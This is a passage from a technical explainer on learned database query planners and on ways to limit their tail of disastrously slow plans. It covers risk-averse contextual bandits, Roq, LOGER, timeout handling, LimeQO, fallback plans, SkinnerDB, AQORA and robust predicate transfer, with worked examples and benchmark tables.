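To help in that case, the set of workloads would have to include altered queries, for example ones with the same encoding but different row counts. The trainer could recompute the counts on random subsets of the database or multiply the stored counts by plausible errors. The second option takes much less computation but could produce combinations of counts that no real database would contain. Either way, a plan that is good only when one particular intermediate result stays small would score badly. It would also be harder for the network to memorise a plan for each encoding, because the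 same encoding would have several outcomes. But if the alterations were too large, the planner might learn to produce mediocre plans for every query to guard against data that never occurs.

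## Has risk-averse learning been tried on query planning?

Farsang and colleagues tried risk-averse learning on a simpler version of the problem, in which the planner chooses one of a few configurations for each query. Using data from Scope, Microsoft's exascale data-processing system, they more than halved the average slowdown and kept almost all of the average improvement. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of CVaR or distributional methods on JoinGym, or on any other planner that builds a join order step by step. The planners Roq and LOGER are designed to be robust, but their training doesn't optimise a risk measure.

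### One decision per query

A contextual bandit is a reinforcement learner whose episodes last a single step. It gets feedback only on the action it takes, so it sometimes has to try actions that look worse.

*Bao* (2020) applied this idea to query planning, with the query as the context and a set of hints for the existing planner as each action. The paper uses the term "tail catastrophe" for learned planners that do better on average but are, for example, 100 times slower on some queries. Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang (2023) presented their method as a remedy for this problem in *Mitigating Tail Catastrophe in Steered Database Query Optimization with Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits*.

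Mineiro and Zhang had already worked on the bandit that Microsoft runs in production. According to *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (2022), an average query has about ten relevant on/off settings, which would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The system considers only plans that differ from the default in one setting, so the bandit has about ten alternatives to the default. Its reward is the fractional reduction in the planner's estimated cost.

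### Expectiles

An ordinary bandit predicts the mean loss of each action by minimising the squared error of its predictions. Farsang and colleagues make the error asymmetric. For a prediction e and an observed loss v, it is

(1 − q)(v − e)² if v is above e

q(e − v)² if v is below e

The expectile is the prediction with the lowest average error. It equals the mean when q is 0.5. When q is 0.2, losses above the prediction have four times the weight of losses below it, which raises the prediction.

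Suppose a configuration has a loss of 0.1 on four queries and 0.9 on a fifth. At q = 0.5 the expectile is the mean, 0.26. At q = 0.2 it is the value at which the weighted distances above and below balance:

0.8 × (0.9 − e) = 0.2 × 4 × (e − 0.1)

This gives e = 0.5. A configuration with a loss of 0.4 on every query has an expectile of 0.4 at any q. A bandit with q = 0.2 would therefore choose this steady configuration, while a risk-neutral bandit would choose the erratic one.

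The paper abbreviates this measure as EVaR and calls it entropic value at risk, a name that usually refers to something else.

An expectile at q = 0.2 is fairly mild risk aversion. If costs can't be negative, it is never more than 0.8/0.2 = 4 times the mean, whereas CVaR at 5% can be 20 times the mean. The earlier rule, which costs 1 on 99 queries and 1,000 on the last, has an expectile of about 40 at q = 0.2, between its mean of 10.99 and its CVaR of 200.8. Minimizing the expectile would still mean choosing the alternative that costs 20 on every query.

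### Why not CVaR?

The bandit needs an elicitable measure, meaning one that a model can learn by minimising an average error over individual outcomes. CVaR is elicitable only together with its threshold b, which is the p95. A model trained to minimise b + E[max(X − b, 0)]/α would learn to predict b rather than CVaR.

The proof behind the algorithm also requires an error that grows at least quadratically as the prediction moves away from the best value, and neither VaR nor CVaR has one. Farsang and colleagues cite a theorem by Johanna Ziegel that leaves expectiles with q up to 0.5 as the only candidates, because no other elicitable measure is coherent and depends solely on the distribution of outcomes. Coherence means, among other things, that diversifying never increases the measured risk.

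These are reasons to avoid CVaR in this algorithm, but they don't apply to CVaR methods that learn or estimate the threshold alongside the policy.

### Exploration and its price

For each query, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the expectile of the loss for each of the A available configurations.
2. It finds the configuration with the lowest prediction. Every other configuration gets a probability of 1 / (A + 4θγ × gap), where the gap is the difference between its prediction and the lowest one. The configuration with the lowest prediction gets the remaining probability.
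3. It picks a configuration at random with these probabilities and observes the loss.
4. It updates the model with the asymmetric error for that configuration.

Here θ is the smaller of q and 1 − q, and a larger γ means less exploration. The table shows an invented example with four configurations and γ = 100. The predictions are the same for both values of q.

| Predicted expectile | Probability at q = 0.5 | Probability at q = 0.2 |
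|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 89.8% | 80.6% |
| 0.35 | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The risk-averse bandit explores more, because extreme expectiles are harder to learn. On about one query in 50, it even picks the configuration it predicts will be terrible. If those plans run on a live system, exploration causes some of the bad outcomes the bandit is supposed to prevent.

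Farsang and colleagues prove a bound that includes the cost of exploration. For each query, regret here is the expectile of the chosen configuration's loss minus the lowest expectile available. Over T queries, the expected total is at most a constant times

(1/θ) × √(A × T × R)

where R is the total excess error of the model's predictions. If R grows slowly, the average regret per query shrinks towards zero. The bound holds for any sequence of queries, even one chosen to mislead the bandit, as long as the model is able to represent the true expectiles.

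Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.2 multiplies the bound by 2.5, so the bandit needs 2.5² ≈ 6 times as many queries for the same guarantee on average regret. In Farsang and colleagues' examples, the bound on R is also proportional to 1/θ, which raises the factor to about 16.

The theory assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, which is awkward for heavy-tailed costs. If a loss of 1 stands for a plan a million times slower than the default, the difference between normal speed and half speed almost disappears. If every plan more than ten times slower than the default gets a loss of 1, a bad plan and a disastrous one look the same to the bandit. JoinGym's reward cap has the same drawback.

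### The experiment with Scope queries

The dataset covers 48,681 queries. For each one, Farsang and colleagues measured how much several configurations changed performance, as a fraction of the default. Each query had between two and 22 configurations to choose from. The average was 4.3, and at least half of the queries had no more than three.

They used the data to build a simulator in which the bandit receives information about a query, chooses a configuration and gets the recorded result. The experiment did not run the risk-averse bandit on live Scope queries.

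They then varied q and compared the average improvement over all queries with the average slowdown among the queries that became slower. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.2 cut the average slowdown by more than 50 per cent and left the average improvement almost unchanged. Lowering q further, which increases risk aversion, didn't always help. For every result with q below 0.0001, another setting was at least as good on both measures and better on one. This fits the theory, since 1/θ is then above 10,000.

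This is the most direct evidence that a risk-averse objective can help a query planner. But the average slowdown among slower queries measures the tail incompletely. If ten queries take twice as long as before, and a new policy also makes ten others take 1 per cent longer, the average slowdown falls from 100 to about 50 per cent, although no query has improved. The average also doesn't show how slow the worst query was, so the result doesn't show whether the method prevents extreme slowdowns that affect one query in 1,000.

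The small loss in average performance may also be specific to this dataset. In a simulation of house sales in Perth, where an overpriced house earns nothing, the same change in q cut failed sales from about 24 per cent to 10 per cent and reduced profit by about 5 per cent. In a simulation of bicycle supply in Chicago, it reduced profit by about 40 per cent.

The Scope experiment resembles JoinGym in that each configuration of a query always gives the same result in the simulator, so the risk comes from queries that look similar to the model but respond differently. But a query over nine tables has 362,880 left-deep join orders, compared with an average of 4.3 configurations per query in the Scope data. Because the bound grows with √A, treating each join order as a separate action would make it about 290 times as large.

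Farsang and colleagues have a second version for very large sets of actions, which replaces A with 1/h. With h = 0.01, the factor is only 100, but the guarantee is weaker because it compares the bandit with a random choice from the best 1 per cent of join orders, not with the best one.

### Roq: accounting for uncertainty when choosing a plan

*Robust Plan Evaluation based on Approximate Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Kamali, Kantere and colleagues, 2024) presents Roq, a system that trains a neural network to predict the running time of each candidate plan and how uncertain that prediction is. The network is trained only to predict accurately, and Roq accounts for risk later, when it chooses between the plans.

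The network has two outputs, an expected running time μ and a variance σ², both on a logarithmic scale. For an observed log running time y, training minimises

ln(σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

plus a constant. Predicting a large variance softens the penalty for a wrong μ but adds to the first term, so the network does best when the variance matches its typical squared error. Kamali and colleagues use this variance to measure plan risk, the uncertainty that comes from the plan itself and the data.

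Roq also measures the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the network has learned. It makes about ten predictions for each plan, each with a random part of the network switched off. If the predictions disagree, the network has probably not learned enough about plans of that kind. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means.

One of Roq's two ways to choose a plan is the conservative rule, which picks the plan with the lowest μ + fσ. Kamali and colleagues tune f on validation queries. If log running times are normally distributed, setting f = 1.645 picks the plan with the lowest predicted p95 running time.

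The other rule minimises suboptimality risk, the probability that a plan is slower than an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Suppose two plans have expected costs of 8 and 10. The first plan has about an 8 per cent chance of having the higher cost if both have a standard deviation of 1, and a 36 per cent chance if both have a standard deviation of 4.

With only two plans and bell-shaped cost distributions, this rule always picks the plan with the lower expected cost, however uncertain that cost is, because that plan's probability of being the slower one stays below one half. Uncertainty can change the choice only when there are more than two plans. The rule also does not account for how much slower a plan might be. A plan that is slightly faster than its rivals 99 times out of 100 and a million times slower the other time has a suboptimality risk of only 1 per cent.

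Kamali and colleagues tested Roq on IBM's Db2 database with the Join Order Benchmark and 1,000 queries each from the Cardinality Estimation Benchmark (CEB) and the Decision Support Benchmark (DSB). CEB uses the same film data as the Join Order Benchmark, and DSB uses generated data that is skewed and correlated. For each query, Db2 produced its default plan and up to 13 others under different hints. The table gives the running time of the chosen plan divided by that of the fastest candidate.

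| Queries | Selection rule | Median | Mean | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEB | expected time only | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.44 | 2.68 |
| CEB | conservative | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| CEB | suboptimality risk | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 1.85 |
| Join Order Benchmark | expected time only | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.86 | 2.87 |
| Join Order Benchmark | conservative | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.56 | 1.84 |
| Join Order Benchmark | suboptimality risk | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.64 | 1.94 |
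| DSB | expected time only | 6.33 | 5.85 | 13.35 | 16.58 |
| DSB | conservative | 4.60 | 5.10 | 11.96 | 14.96 |
| DSB | suboptimality risk | 3.76 | 5.36 | 11.15 | 14.17 |

Both rules lowered the p99 by about a third on the film data and by 10 to 15 per cent on DSB. The median plan became slightly slower on CEB but faster on the other two sets.

The p99 figures are rough because each test set had only about 100 queries, so the p99 is close to the single worst result. Kamali and colleagues also stopped any plan that took more than about ten times as long as the fastest one found so far. The experiment therefore shows that caution can reduce moderate slowdowns, but it couldn't have measured a tail like JoinGym's.

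Much of Roq's advantage over other learned planners came from its better predictions. Without either rule, its total running time was on average 22.5 per cent lower than those of Neo, Bao, Balsa and Lero (which learns to rank plans). The reduction was 23.0 per cent with the suboptimality rule and 17.3 per cent with the conservative rule.

Kamali and colleagues conclude that plan risk matters more than the network's uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Their DSB results don't fit this conclusion well. The conservative rule had a p99 of 17.10 when it used only plan risk, which was worse than using no rule, and 14.75 when it used only the network's uncertainty. The network also chose worst on DSB, so knowing when not to trust it may have been especially useful there.

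*Reqo* (2025) criticises such methods for training the cost model without comparisons between plans, which prevents it from learning how much weight to give uncertainty. Roq's training also lacks these comparisons, and the weight in its conservative rule, f, is tuned separately.

### LOGER: giving disasters less weight in training

LOGER, an earlier planner (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023), learns join orders by reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues wanted to keep erratic running times from disrupting training. At each join, LOGER can forbid one join algorithm and let PostgreSQL choose among the rest.

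LOGER measures a plan's running time relative to PostgreSQL's plan for the same query. It makes two changes to this number before learning from it. The first, reward weighting, keeps a poor choice of join algorithm from making a good join order look bad:

target = 0.1 × best time with these join algorithms + 0.9 × best time with any

Both are the best times recorded so far for the same joins. If a join order took 50 times as long as PostgreSQL's plan with one set of algorithms but only 0.8 times as long with another, the target for the slow version is 5.72 instead of 50.

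LOGER then compresses the result x logarithmically, using ln(1 + x) for plans faster than PostgreSQL's and ln(2 + ln x) for the rest.

| Relative running time | Value used in training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.76 |

LOGER's objective adds little penalty for extreme slowdowns, whereas a risk-averse objective would emphasize them. Going from 100 times slower to a million times slower adds only 0.87 to the penalty, about as much as going from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline latency. If LOGER had to use one rule for 100 queries, its objective would favor a million-fold slowdown on one of them over a 20-fold slowdown on all the others.

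Chen and colleagues found no severe slowdowns when they tested LOGER on the Join Order Benchmark. They trained it on 80 queries and tested it on 33, one from each template. LOGER's total running time on the test queries was 48 per cent of PostgreSQL's. The largest slowdown was under half a second, and the largest saving was about five seconds. Half a second could still be a large relative slowdown for a short query, and a test of 33 queries would probably miss a failure that affects one query in 100.

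Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the design one at a time. The last column shows how much the total varied over the final 50 passes through the training queries.

| Version | Total test time relative to PostgreSQL | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full LOGER | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Without reward weighting | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| With ln(x + 1) for all plans | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Choosing join algorithms directly | 0.57 | 0.11 |

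Compressing the slow plans more strongly made training more stable and the final planner faster. This is some evidence that a planner can avoid disastrously slow plans without giving them extra weight. LOGER did much worse in Lee and colleagues' later comparison, but the test queries came from templates it had not trained on.

### No direct test on join ordering yet

*JoinGym* recommended risk-sensitive methods in 2023, but no test has been published, and computing time does not easily explain why. A million training steps produce roughly 110,000 plans, which the simulator can process in about two minutes at a thousand queries a second. Training the network takes additional time. Part of the reason may be that database researchers have paid little attention to the choice of learning algorithm. *A Novel Framework Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Join Order Selection* (2024) says that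 earlier work had not examined which variants of reinforcement learning suit the problem.

A simple experiment would be to train the same algorithm on the mean and on CVaR, each with and without the reward cap. If removing the cap shortened the tail on new queries as much as switching to CVaR did, the risk-sensitive objective would be unnecessary. If only CVaR without the cap shortened it, that would be the first direct support for the recommendation in *JoinGym*.

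A risk-averse algorithm has to be compared with the same algorithm trained on the mean, because PostgreSQL is too easy to beat on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues report that PostgreSQL's plans for the test queries had a mean cost multiple of 61,000, a p90 of 5,000 and a p99 of 2.3 million. TD3 with prioritised replay did better on all three measures without risk-sensitive training.

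## Can disastrous plans be stopped without changing the objective?

Ryan Marcus, first author on the Neo and Bao papers, agrees with Wang and colleagues about the problem but took a different approach to fixing it. In *Neo, 6 years and 600 citations later*, Marcus (2025) concludes that the tail matters more than the mean. Neo minimised mean running time, so it would make the mean a few seconds shorter even if that made p99 several minutes longer. Such trades are easy to find because slowing one query in 100 by three minutes adds only 1.8 seconds to the mean, and the mean still falls if the other 99 queries each run two seconds faster.

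Bao was the response to disastrous plans, but it didn't optimise a tail measure. It adjusted the existing planner rather than replacing it, and Microsoft and Meta, which adopted it, tested each new plan before using it. Most of the other remedies also limit what a bad plan can do instead of penalising bad plans more heavily in training.

### Restricting and checking the choice of plan

Bao picks one of 49 combinations of six PostgreSQL settings, and PostgreSQL then builds the plan itself. Three settings each allow or forbid a join algorithm, and the other three each allow or forbid a way of reading a table. At least one of each must be allowed, which leaves (2³ − 1) × (2³ − 1) = 49 combinations. In *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization*, Yi, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that a plan built by PostgreSQL in this way is much more likely to be reasonable than one that a learned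 model specifies in detail.

Restricting a planner's choices makes bad plans rarer, but it doesn't limit how bad they can be. The slides for Marcus's 2026 talk *Next Steps for Learned Query Optimization* give an example from the Join Order Benchmark. When PostgreSQL may not use nested-loop joins, query 16b speeds up from 60.2 to 21.2 seconds, but query 24b slows down from 0.4 to 19.7 seconds, almost 50-fold. A planner that decides only whether to allow these joins can therefore still make a serious mistake.

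Some planners also rule out dangerous plans directly. According to Tian, the engineers of Microsoft's Scope system forbade Cartesian products and limited the output of internal joins to fewer than 1,000 × 1,000 rows per matching key. In JoinGym, forbidding Cartesian products removed the most extreme plans but left a heavy tail.

Microsoft's steered optimizer for Scope changes only one setting at a time and has a validation model to prevent slowdowns. Yi and colleagues describe the core of the approach as offline execution, in which the system runs a candidate plan away from live traffic and adopts it only if it beats the default.

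A check can use less computation by measuring the data instead of running the plan. *Risk-Aware GPU-Assisted Cardinality Estimation for Cost-Based Query Optimizers* (Chang, 2025) describes a check that runs when the planner's statistics look unreliable, for example when two counts of the distinct values in a column differ by at least 25 per cent. A graphics processor then samples the table and measures how many rows pass the filters.

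The system checked about 37 per cent of a set of join queries for which PostgreSQL kept changing its plans. The p99 of execution time fell from 21.0 to 20.8 milliseconds, but the checks took up to about 2.5 milliseconds, so the p99 of total time rose to 22.7 milliseconds. On a workload with stable plans, the total p99 rose from 6.8 to 17.3 milliseconds, although the system checked only 5 per cent of the queries. In a separate test, the p99 fell from 19.1 to 12.4 milliseconds.

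A few milliseconds of overhead would be worth it to avoid a plan that runs for hours, but these queries finished in about 20 milliseconds anyway, so there was little time to save. An abstract for another of Marcus's talks, published by the University of Cambridge (2025), states the general principle that the overhead of reinforcement learning in databases should match the potential gain from better decisions.

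### Timeouts during training

A bad query plan can run for days, so a learned planner spends most of its training time running its worst plans unless something stops them. Mistakes in a video game end much sooner. Marcus gives the example of Pac-Man, where a bad player soon meets a ghost and starts again.

Balsa stopped a plan once it had run for a fixed multiple of the best time known for that query. If the best plan so far took 10 seconds and the multiple was two, Balsa would stop a new plan after 20 seconds and record 20 seconds as its running time, whether the plan needed one more second or four more days. Yi and colleagues object that this trains the model to rate a possibly disastrous plan as only twice as slow as the best one.

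Their remedy is to treat the 20 seconds as a lower bound. For a plan that hit a timeout τ, the training error for a prediction ŷ is

(ŷ − τ)² if ŷ is below τ, and 0 otherwise

If a plan is stopped at 20 seconds, a prediction of 12 seconds gets an error of 8² = 64, because the plan certainly takes longer than that. A prediction of 500 seconds gets no error, because it could be right. The ordinary squared error would be 480² = 230,400, which would push the next prediction back towards 20. To cut a three-hour workload to an hour and a half, the neural version of the system needed 0.5 hours of test runs with the corrected error and 0.9 hours without it.

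The correction removes a false signal, but the model still has no measurement that distinguishes a 21-second plan from a four-day one. Training on CVaR wouldn't help with that, because the timeout stops slow plans before anyone can measure how far they would have exceeded it.

Timeouts in training don't protect users afterwards unless the live system has them too. Not every database offers the necessary controls. Hong and Marcus had to work around DuckDB's lack of both timeouts and an interface for plan hints.

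### Testing plans away from live queries

Marcus's 2026 slides also explain why database vendors turned down reinforcement learning on live systems. Vendors would end a trial if the planner needed even an hour of training before it became useful. Exploration caused unpredictable slowdowns, and engineers didn't want to be called in the middle of the night to deal with them. They were also wary of adding one complex component to another. Vendors did accept offline learning, with a cache of good plans that the live system could reuse.

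LimeQO, the system of Yi and colleagues, tries to spend the offline time well. It treats the workload as a table with a row for each query and a column for each of Bao's 49 combinations of settings. Every cell is a running time, and at first LimeQO knows only the column for the default plans. These numbers, in seconds, are from Marcus's slides:

| Query | Default plan | Alternative plan |
|---|---|---|
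| 1 | 23 | 43 |
| 2 | 21 | 8 |
| 3 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 22 | 32 |

Running all four alternatives to the end takes 93 seconds. Two are faster than the default and together save 13 + 8 = 21 seconds each time the workload runs again. LimeQO stops an alternative once it has run for as long as the best known plan took, so it finds the same two improvements in 23 + 8 + 10 + 22 = 63 seconds.

To decide what to test next, LimeQO predicts the empty cells. It assumes that queries which respond alike to some settings will respond alike to others, much as a shop recommends books by comparing customers. Each query and each combination of settings gets five numbers, and multiplying them pairwise and adding up gives the predicted time. LimeQO then tests the plans with the highest ratio

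(best time so far − predicted time) / predicted time

A plan that might cut a query from 20 seconds to 5 would save 15 seconds per run and take 5 seconds to test, a ratio of 3. A plan that might cut a query from 100 seconds to 80 would save 20 seconds per run but take 80 seconds to test, a ratio of 0.25.

On 3,133 film queries, the default plans took 2.94 hours in total. After 1.5 hours of offline testing, LimeQO's choices took 1.45 hours. Using the best combination for each query would have taken 1.02 hours, but finding these combinations by testing everything would take 12 days.

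LimeQO's main attraction is its guarantee that no query becomes slower, as long as the live system uses only plans that beat the default in a test, the query's running time is consistent, and the data doesn't change. A new query always gets the default plan the first time. LimeQO therefore avoids the problem that the planners in JoinGym couldn't solve, which was having to plan unfamiliar queries without testing any plans.

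New queries don't benefit from this, and how much that matters depends on the workload. Yi and colleagues cite studies of Amazon's Redshift database in which more than half of the queries recurred within 24 hours and 80 per cent within a month, so the remaining fifth would gain nothing.

The guarantee weakens slowly as the data changes. In the Stack data, the best combination changed for 1 per cent of queries after a month and for 21 per cent after two years. The choices from 2017 still reduced the total time on the 2019 data from 1.46 to 1.26 hours, although some queries could have become slower than the default. According to Tian, SQL Server can deal with such slowdowns by monitoring running times and returning to the last plan that worked well. Users would still experience at least one slow run before the correction.

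Yi and colleagues mention that an operator could also have LimeQO minimise tail latency instead of total time. This would change the order in which LimeQO tests queries, but not how it chooses between tested plans, because it always uses the fastest one for each query.

The order in which a search works on queries also needs some care. One experiment added a query that writes a large result to a file and takes 576.5 seconds whatever the settings. A simple search that always worked on the slowest query kept returning to this one and wasted time. A search for a lower p99 could waste time the same way if it ignored whether a slow query has a faster plan.

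### Stopping a plan and going back to the old one

New queries need a safeguard that works during execution. The simplest is to start the learned plan, stop it if it takes too long, and run the old planner's plan instead. For example, if the old plan takes 10 seconds, a limit of twice that would stop the learned plan after 20 seconds.

| Learned plan alone | With the fallback | Multiple of the old time |
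|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| 19 seconds | 19 seconds | 1.9 |
| 21 seconds | 20 + 10 = 30 seconds | 3 |
| 38 days | 20 + 10 = 30 seconds | 3 |

If a new plan is stopped at twice the old plan's time and the query is rerun with the old plan, the query takes at most three times as long as before. In general, a limit of k times the old time gives a worst case of k + 1 times the old time. Lowering the limit to the old time would reduce the worst case to twice the old time, but it would also stop plans that are only slightly slower. For example, if the old plan takes 10 seconds, a new plan that needs 11 would be stopped at 10, and the query would take 20 seconds in total.

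The average also becomes manageable. Suppose the learned planner halves the running time of most queries and fails disastrously on a share f. With the fallback, the average multiple of the old time is

0.5 × (1 − f) + 3f

which stays below 1 as long as f is below 0.2. If one plan in 100 would take 330,000 times as long as the old one, the average is about 3,300 without the fallback and 0.525 with it. A planner with a very heavy tail can therefore still be worth using.

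The calculation assumes that the system knows how long the old plan takes, but for a new query it has only an estimate. If the estimate is 100 seconds and the old plan needs 10, the system lets the bad plan run for 200 seconds before switching, and the total of 210 seconds is 21 times the old time. The bad plan can also fill memory or slow down other queries before it reaches the limit. And the guarantee is only relative to the old planner, whose plans are sometimes terrible.

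The hybrid system in *SkinnerDB* (Trummer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) deals with the unknown running time by running the old plan for one unit of time, then two, then four, and so on, restarting it each time. Between these attempts, the system spends equal amounts of time on join orders that it is learning.

Suppose the old plan needs just over eight units and the learned orders never finish. The failed attempts with the old plan take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, the learning takes another 15, and the last attempt takes just over eight. The total is just over 38 units, or about 4.75 times the old plan's time. Trummer and colleagues prove that the total never exceeds five times the old plan's time.

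On the Join Order Benchmark, this hybrid increased PostgreSQL's total time from 726 to 2,658 seconds. With MonetDB running on a single thread, it cut the total from 986 to 762 seconds and the longest query from 409 to 114 seconds. Without the hybrid, MonetDB had spent most of its time on two queries with very poor join orders, the kind of problem the hybrid is meant to fix.

### Learning while the query runs

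The full version of SkinnerDB dispenses with the old planner. It divides the execution of a query into thousands of short slices per second and can use a different join order in each. At every step it picks the next table with the highest value of

average progress + w × √(ln(visits to this point) / visits to this choice)

The first term favours choices that have worked well so far, and the second favours those that have rarely been tried. The weight w sets the balance. A special execution engine saves the position reached in each join order, so switching between orders loses very little work.

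A bad join order can then waste a slice of time, but not the whole query. Trummer and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the gap between the expected running time and that of the best join order. For a query that joins m tables, the expected time is at most about m times the best time once there is enough data to process, or about nine times for nine tables. The proof covers a slightly simplified version of the algorithm and treats the time spent switching between join orders as negligible.

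The measured results were much better than the bound. On a single thread, SkinnerDB ran the Join Order Benchmark in 183 seconds, and its longest query took 9 seconds. PostgreSQL took 726 seconds, and its longest query took 59. Replacing the learning with random choices raised SkinnerDB's total to 2,268 seconds and its longest query to 332. With many threads, MonetDB had a lower total than SkinnerDB, 105 seconds versus 135, but its longest query took 26 seconds, compared with 7 for SkinnerDB.

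SkinnerDB learns about each query from that query alone, so it has no training set to overfit and no encoding that could hide a difference between two queries. Marcus's talk ends with the related idea of letting reinforcement learning choose how the engine processes each small batch of rows. A query has a thousand or more batches, so the occasional wrong choice averages out.

AQORA (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) revises the plan of a running query less often. It works with Spark SQL, which spreads a query over many machines and executes it in stages. After a stage, AQORA receives the actual row counts and can move a table forward in the join order or make other changes. In one query, Spark had just read a table and found only one matching row. AQORA moved that table to the front of the join order, and the query ran in a little over half the time.

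A JoinGym policy does not have these row counts. He et al. tested AQORA on the Join Order Benchmark with ten times the usual data and a limit of 300 seconds per query. Under Spark's default settings, 10 of the 113 queries ran out of time or memory. With AQORA, none did, and the total time fell by 47 per cent.

The improvement was uneven, since 11 queries became more than 20 per cent slower. AQORA has no guarantee like SkinnerDB's, and when the data changed after training, its execution was up to 35 per cent slower than after training on the full data.

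AQORA's objective can't explain its absence of failures, because it gives long running times less weight than a linear penalty would. Apart from a small term for moving data between machines, the return is minus the square root of the running time. One query of 300 seconds therefore receives a penalty of 17.3, the same as two queries of 75 seconds combined, which take half as long in total. A failure is also counted as about 300 seconds. Like LOGER, AQORA avoided disasters in its tests while training on a compressed penalty.

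### Making the join order matter less

These methods all try to avoid a bad join order or abandon it in time. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Debunking the Myth of Join Ordering*, instead change the execution engine so that a bad order does little harm. Their method, robust predicate transfer, removes rows that can't contribute to the answer before the first join begins.

It does so with Bloom filters, which are compact summaries of the values in a column. A Bloom filter never rejects a value that is present, but in this system it wrongly accepts about 2 per cent of those that aren't. The method builds a filter from one table, uses it to drop the rows that don't match from a neighbouring table, and then builds the next filter from the rows that remain. It works through all the tables in one direction and then back, so every condition in the query can remove rows from every table.

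In the German film example, only four films pass both conditions, and they have 80 cast entries. After the filters have done their work, ignoring the few wrong acceptances, the link table is down to 4 rows and the cast table from 20,000 to 80. The two join orders from the first table of the example then look like this:

| | Rows without filtering | Rows after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Companies-first plan | 124 | 4 + 4 + 80 = 88 |
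| Cast-first plan | 20,880 | 80 + 80 + 80 = 240 |

The gap shrinks from a factor of 168 to less than three. The database still has to read the 20,000 cast entries once to filter them, but it no longer carries them from join to join.

The idea goes back to an algorithm by Mihalis Yannakakis, which guarantees that the work grows only with the combined size of the tables and the answer. The guarantee requires an acyclic query, roughly one whose join conditions don't form a loop. Some acyclic queries that join tables on several columns at once still have dangerous join orders, and Zhao and colleagues add a test to detect those orders.

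They built the method into DuckDB and ran each query with between 20 and 1,000 random join orders, leaving out Cartesian products. For each acyclic query, they divided the longest running time by the shortest. These are the highest ratios in each benchmark:

| Benchmark and plan shape | DuckDB | With robust predicate transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Join Order Benchmark, left-deep | 371 | 1.6 |
| Join Order Benchmark, bushy | 1,747 | 7.7 |
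| TPC-DS, left-deep | 224 | 1.5 |
| TPC-DS, bushy | 1,226 | 4.2 |

With these ratios, a planner that picked left-deep orders at random would be fairly safe. The method also made queries run about 1.5 times as fast on average with DuckDB's own join orders. For cyclic queries, however, the gap between the best and the worst order remained huge. About 6 per cent of the queries in the benchmarks were cyclic, so one query in 100 could in principle still get a disastrous plan.

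Many commercial systems already have something similar. Tian reports that most modern databases filter tables with Bloom filters or bitmaps before joining them, and that SQL Server's version achieves results equivalent to Yannakakis's algorithm for acyclic joins.

### Combining safeguards with a risk-sensitive objective

A risk-sensitive objective and a safeguard provide different guarantees. Suppose a planner's CVaR at the 5% level is 2 over 1,000 queries, with each query's time measured as a multiple of its time under the old planner. The worst 50 queries then average 2, but one of them could still take 51 times as long as before if the other 49 took the same time as before. The CVaR also covers only the measured queries, so the next query could be worse than all of them.

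| Method | Limit on the running time of one query | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among hints | none | |
| Verified plans | the default plan's time | same query, unchanged data, consistent timing |
| Fallback at twice the old time | 3 times the old plan's time | the old plan's time is known |
| SkinnerDB's hybrid | 5 times the old plan's time | negligible switching time |
| Robust predicate transfer | proportional to the size of tables and answer | acyclic query, safe join order |
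| Training on CVaR | none | |

The objective can make the planner choose better plans in the first place, which no fallback does. A fallback also affects training, because it changes how long a bad plan makes the user wait. If the limit is 20 seconds and the old plan takes 10, the user waits 30 seconds whether the new plan would have taken 21 seconds or four days, so the trainer should record 30 seconds in both cases. This is a cap, like the one on JoinGym's reward, but here the capped value is the user's actual wait, so no information is missing.

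It also puts disasters in the range where the choice of objective matters. Suppose planner P halves the running time of 98 queries out of 100 and chooses a disastrous plan for the other two, while planner Q cuts the running time of every query by 20%.

| | Planner P | Planner Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean without a fallback | about 6,600 | 0.8 |
| Mean with the fallback | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| CVaR at 5% with the fallback | 1.5 | 0.8 |

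The first row assumes that each disastrous plan takes 330,000 times the old time. Without a fallback, training on the mean already favours Q, so CVaR adds nothing. With a fallback, training on the mean favours P, while CVaR favours Q. The choice then depends on whether users would accept two queries taking three times as long as before in exchange for faster queries otherwise.

A database could therefore use verified plans for repeated queries and a learned planner with a fallback for new ones. The planner could train on mean performance, CVaR or a mixture, always measured with the fallback in place. More reliable training, as in RELOAD, might reduce how often the fallback is needed. Cautious selection rules, such as Roq's or the risk-averse bandit's, could choose which new plans to try, and offline tests would keep the bandit's exploration from affecting users. If the engine also filters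 tables before joining them, the planner has fewer disastrous join orders to avoid, and part of its training could focus on the cyclic queries that remain dangerous.
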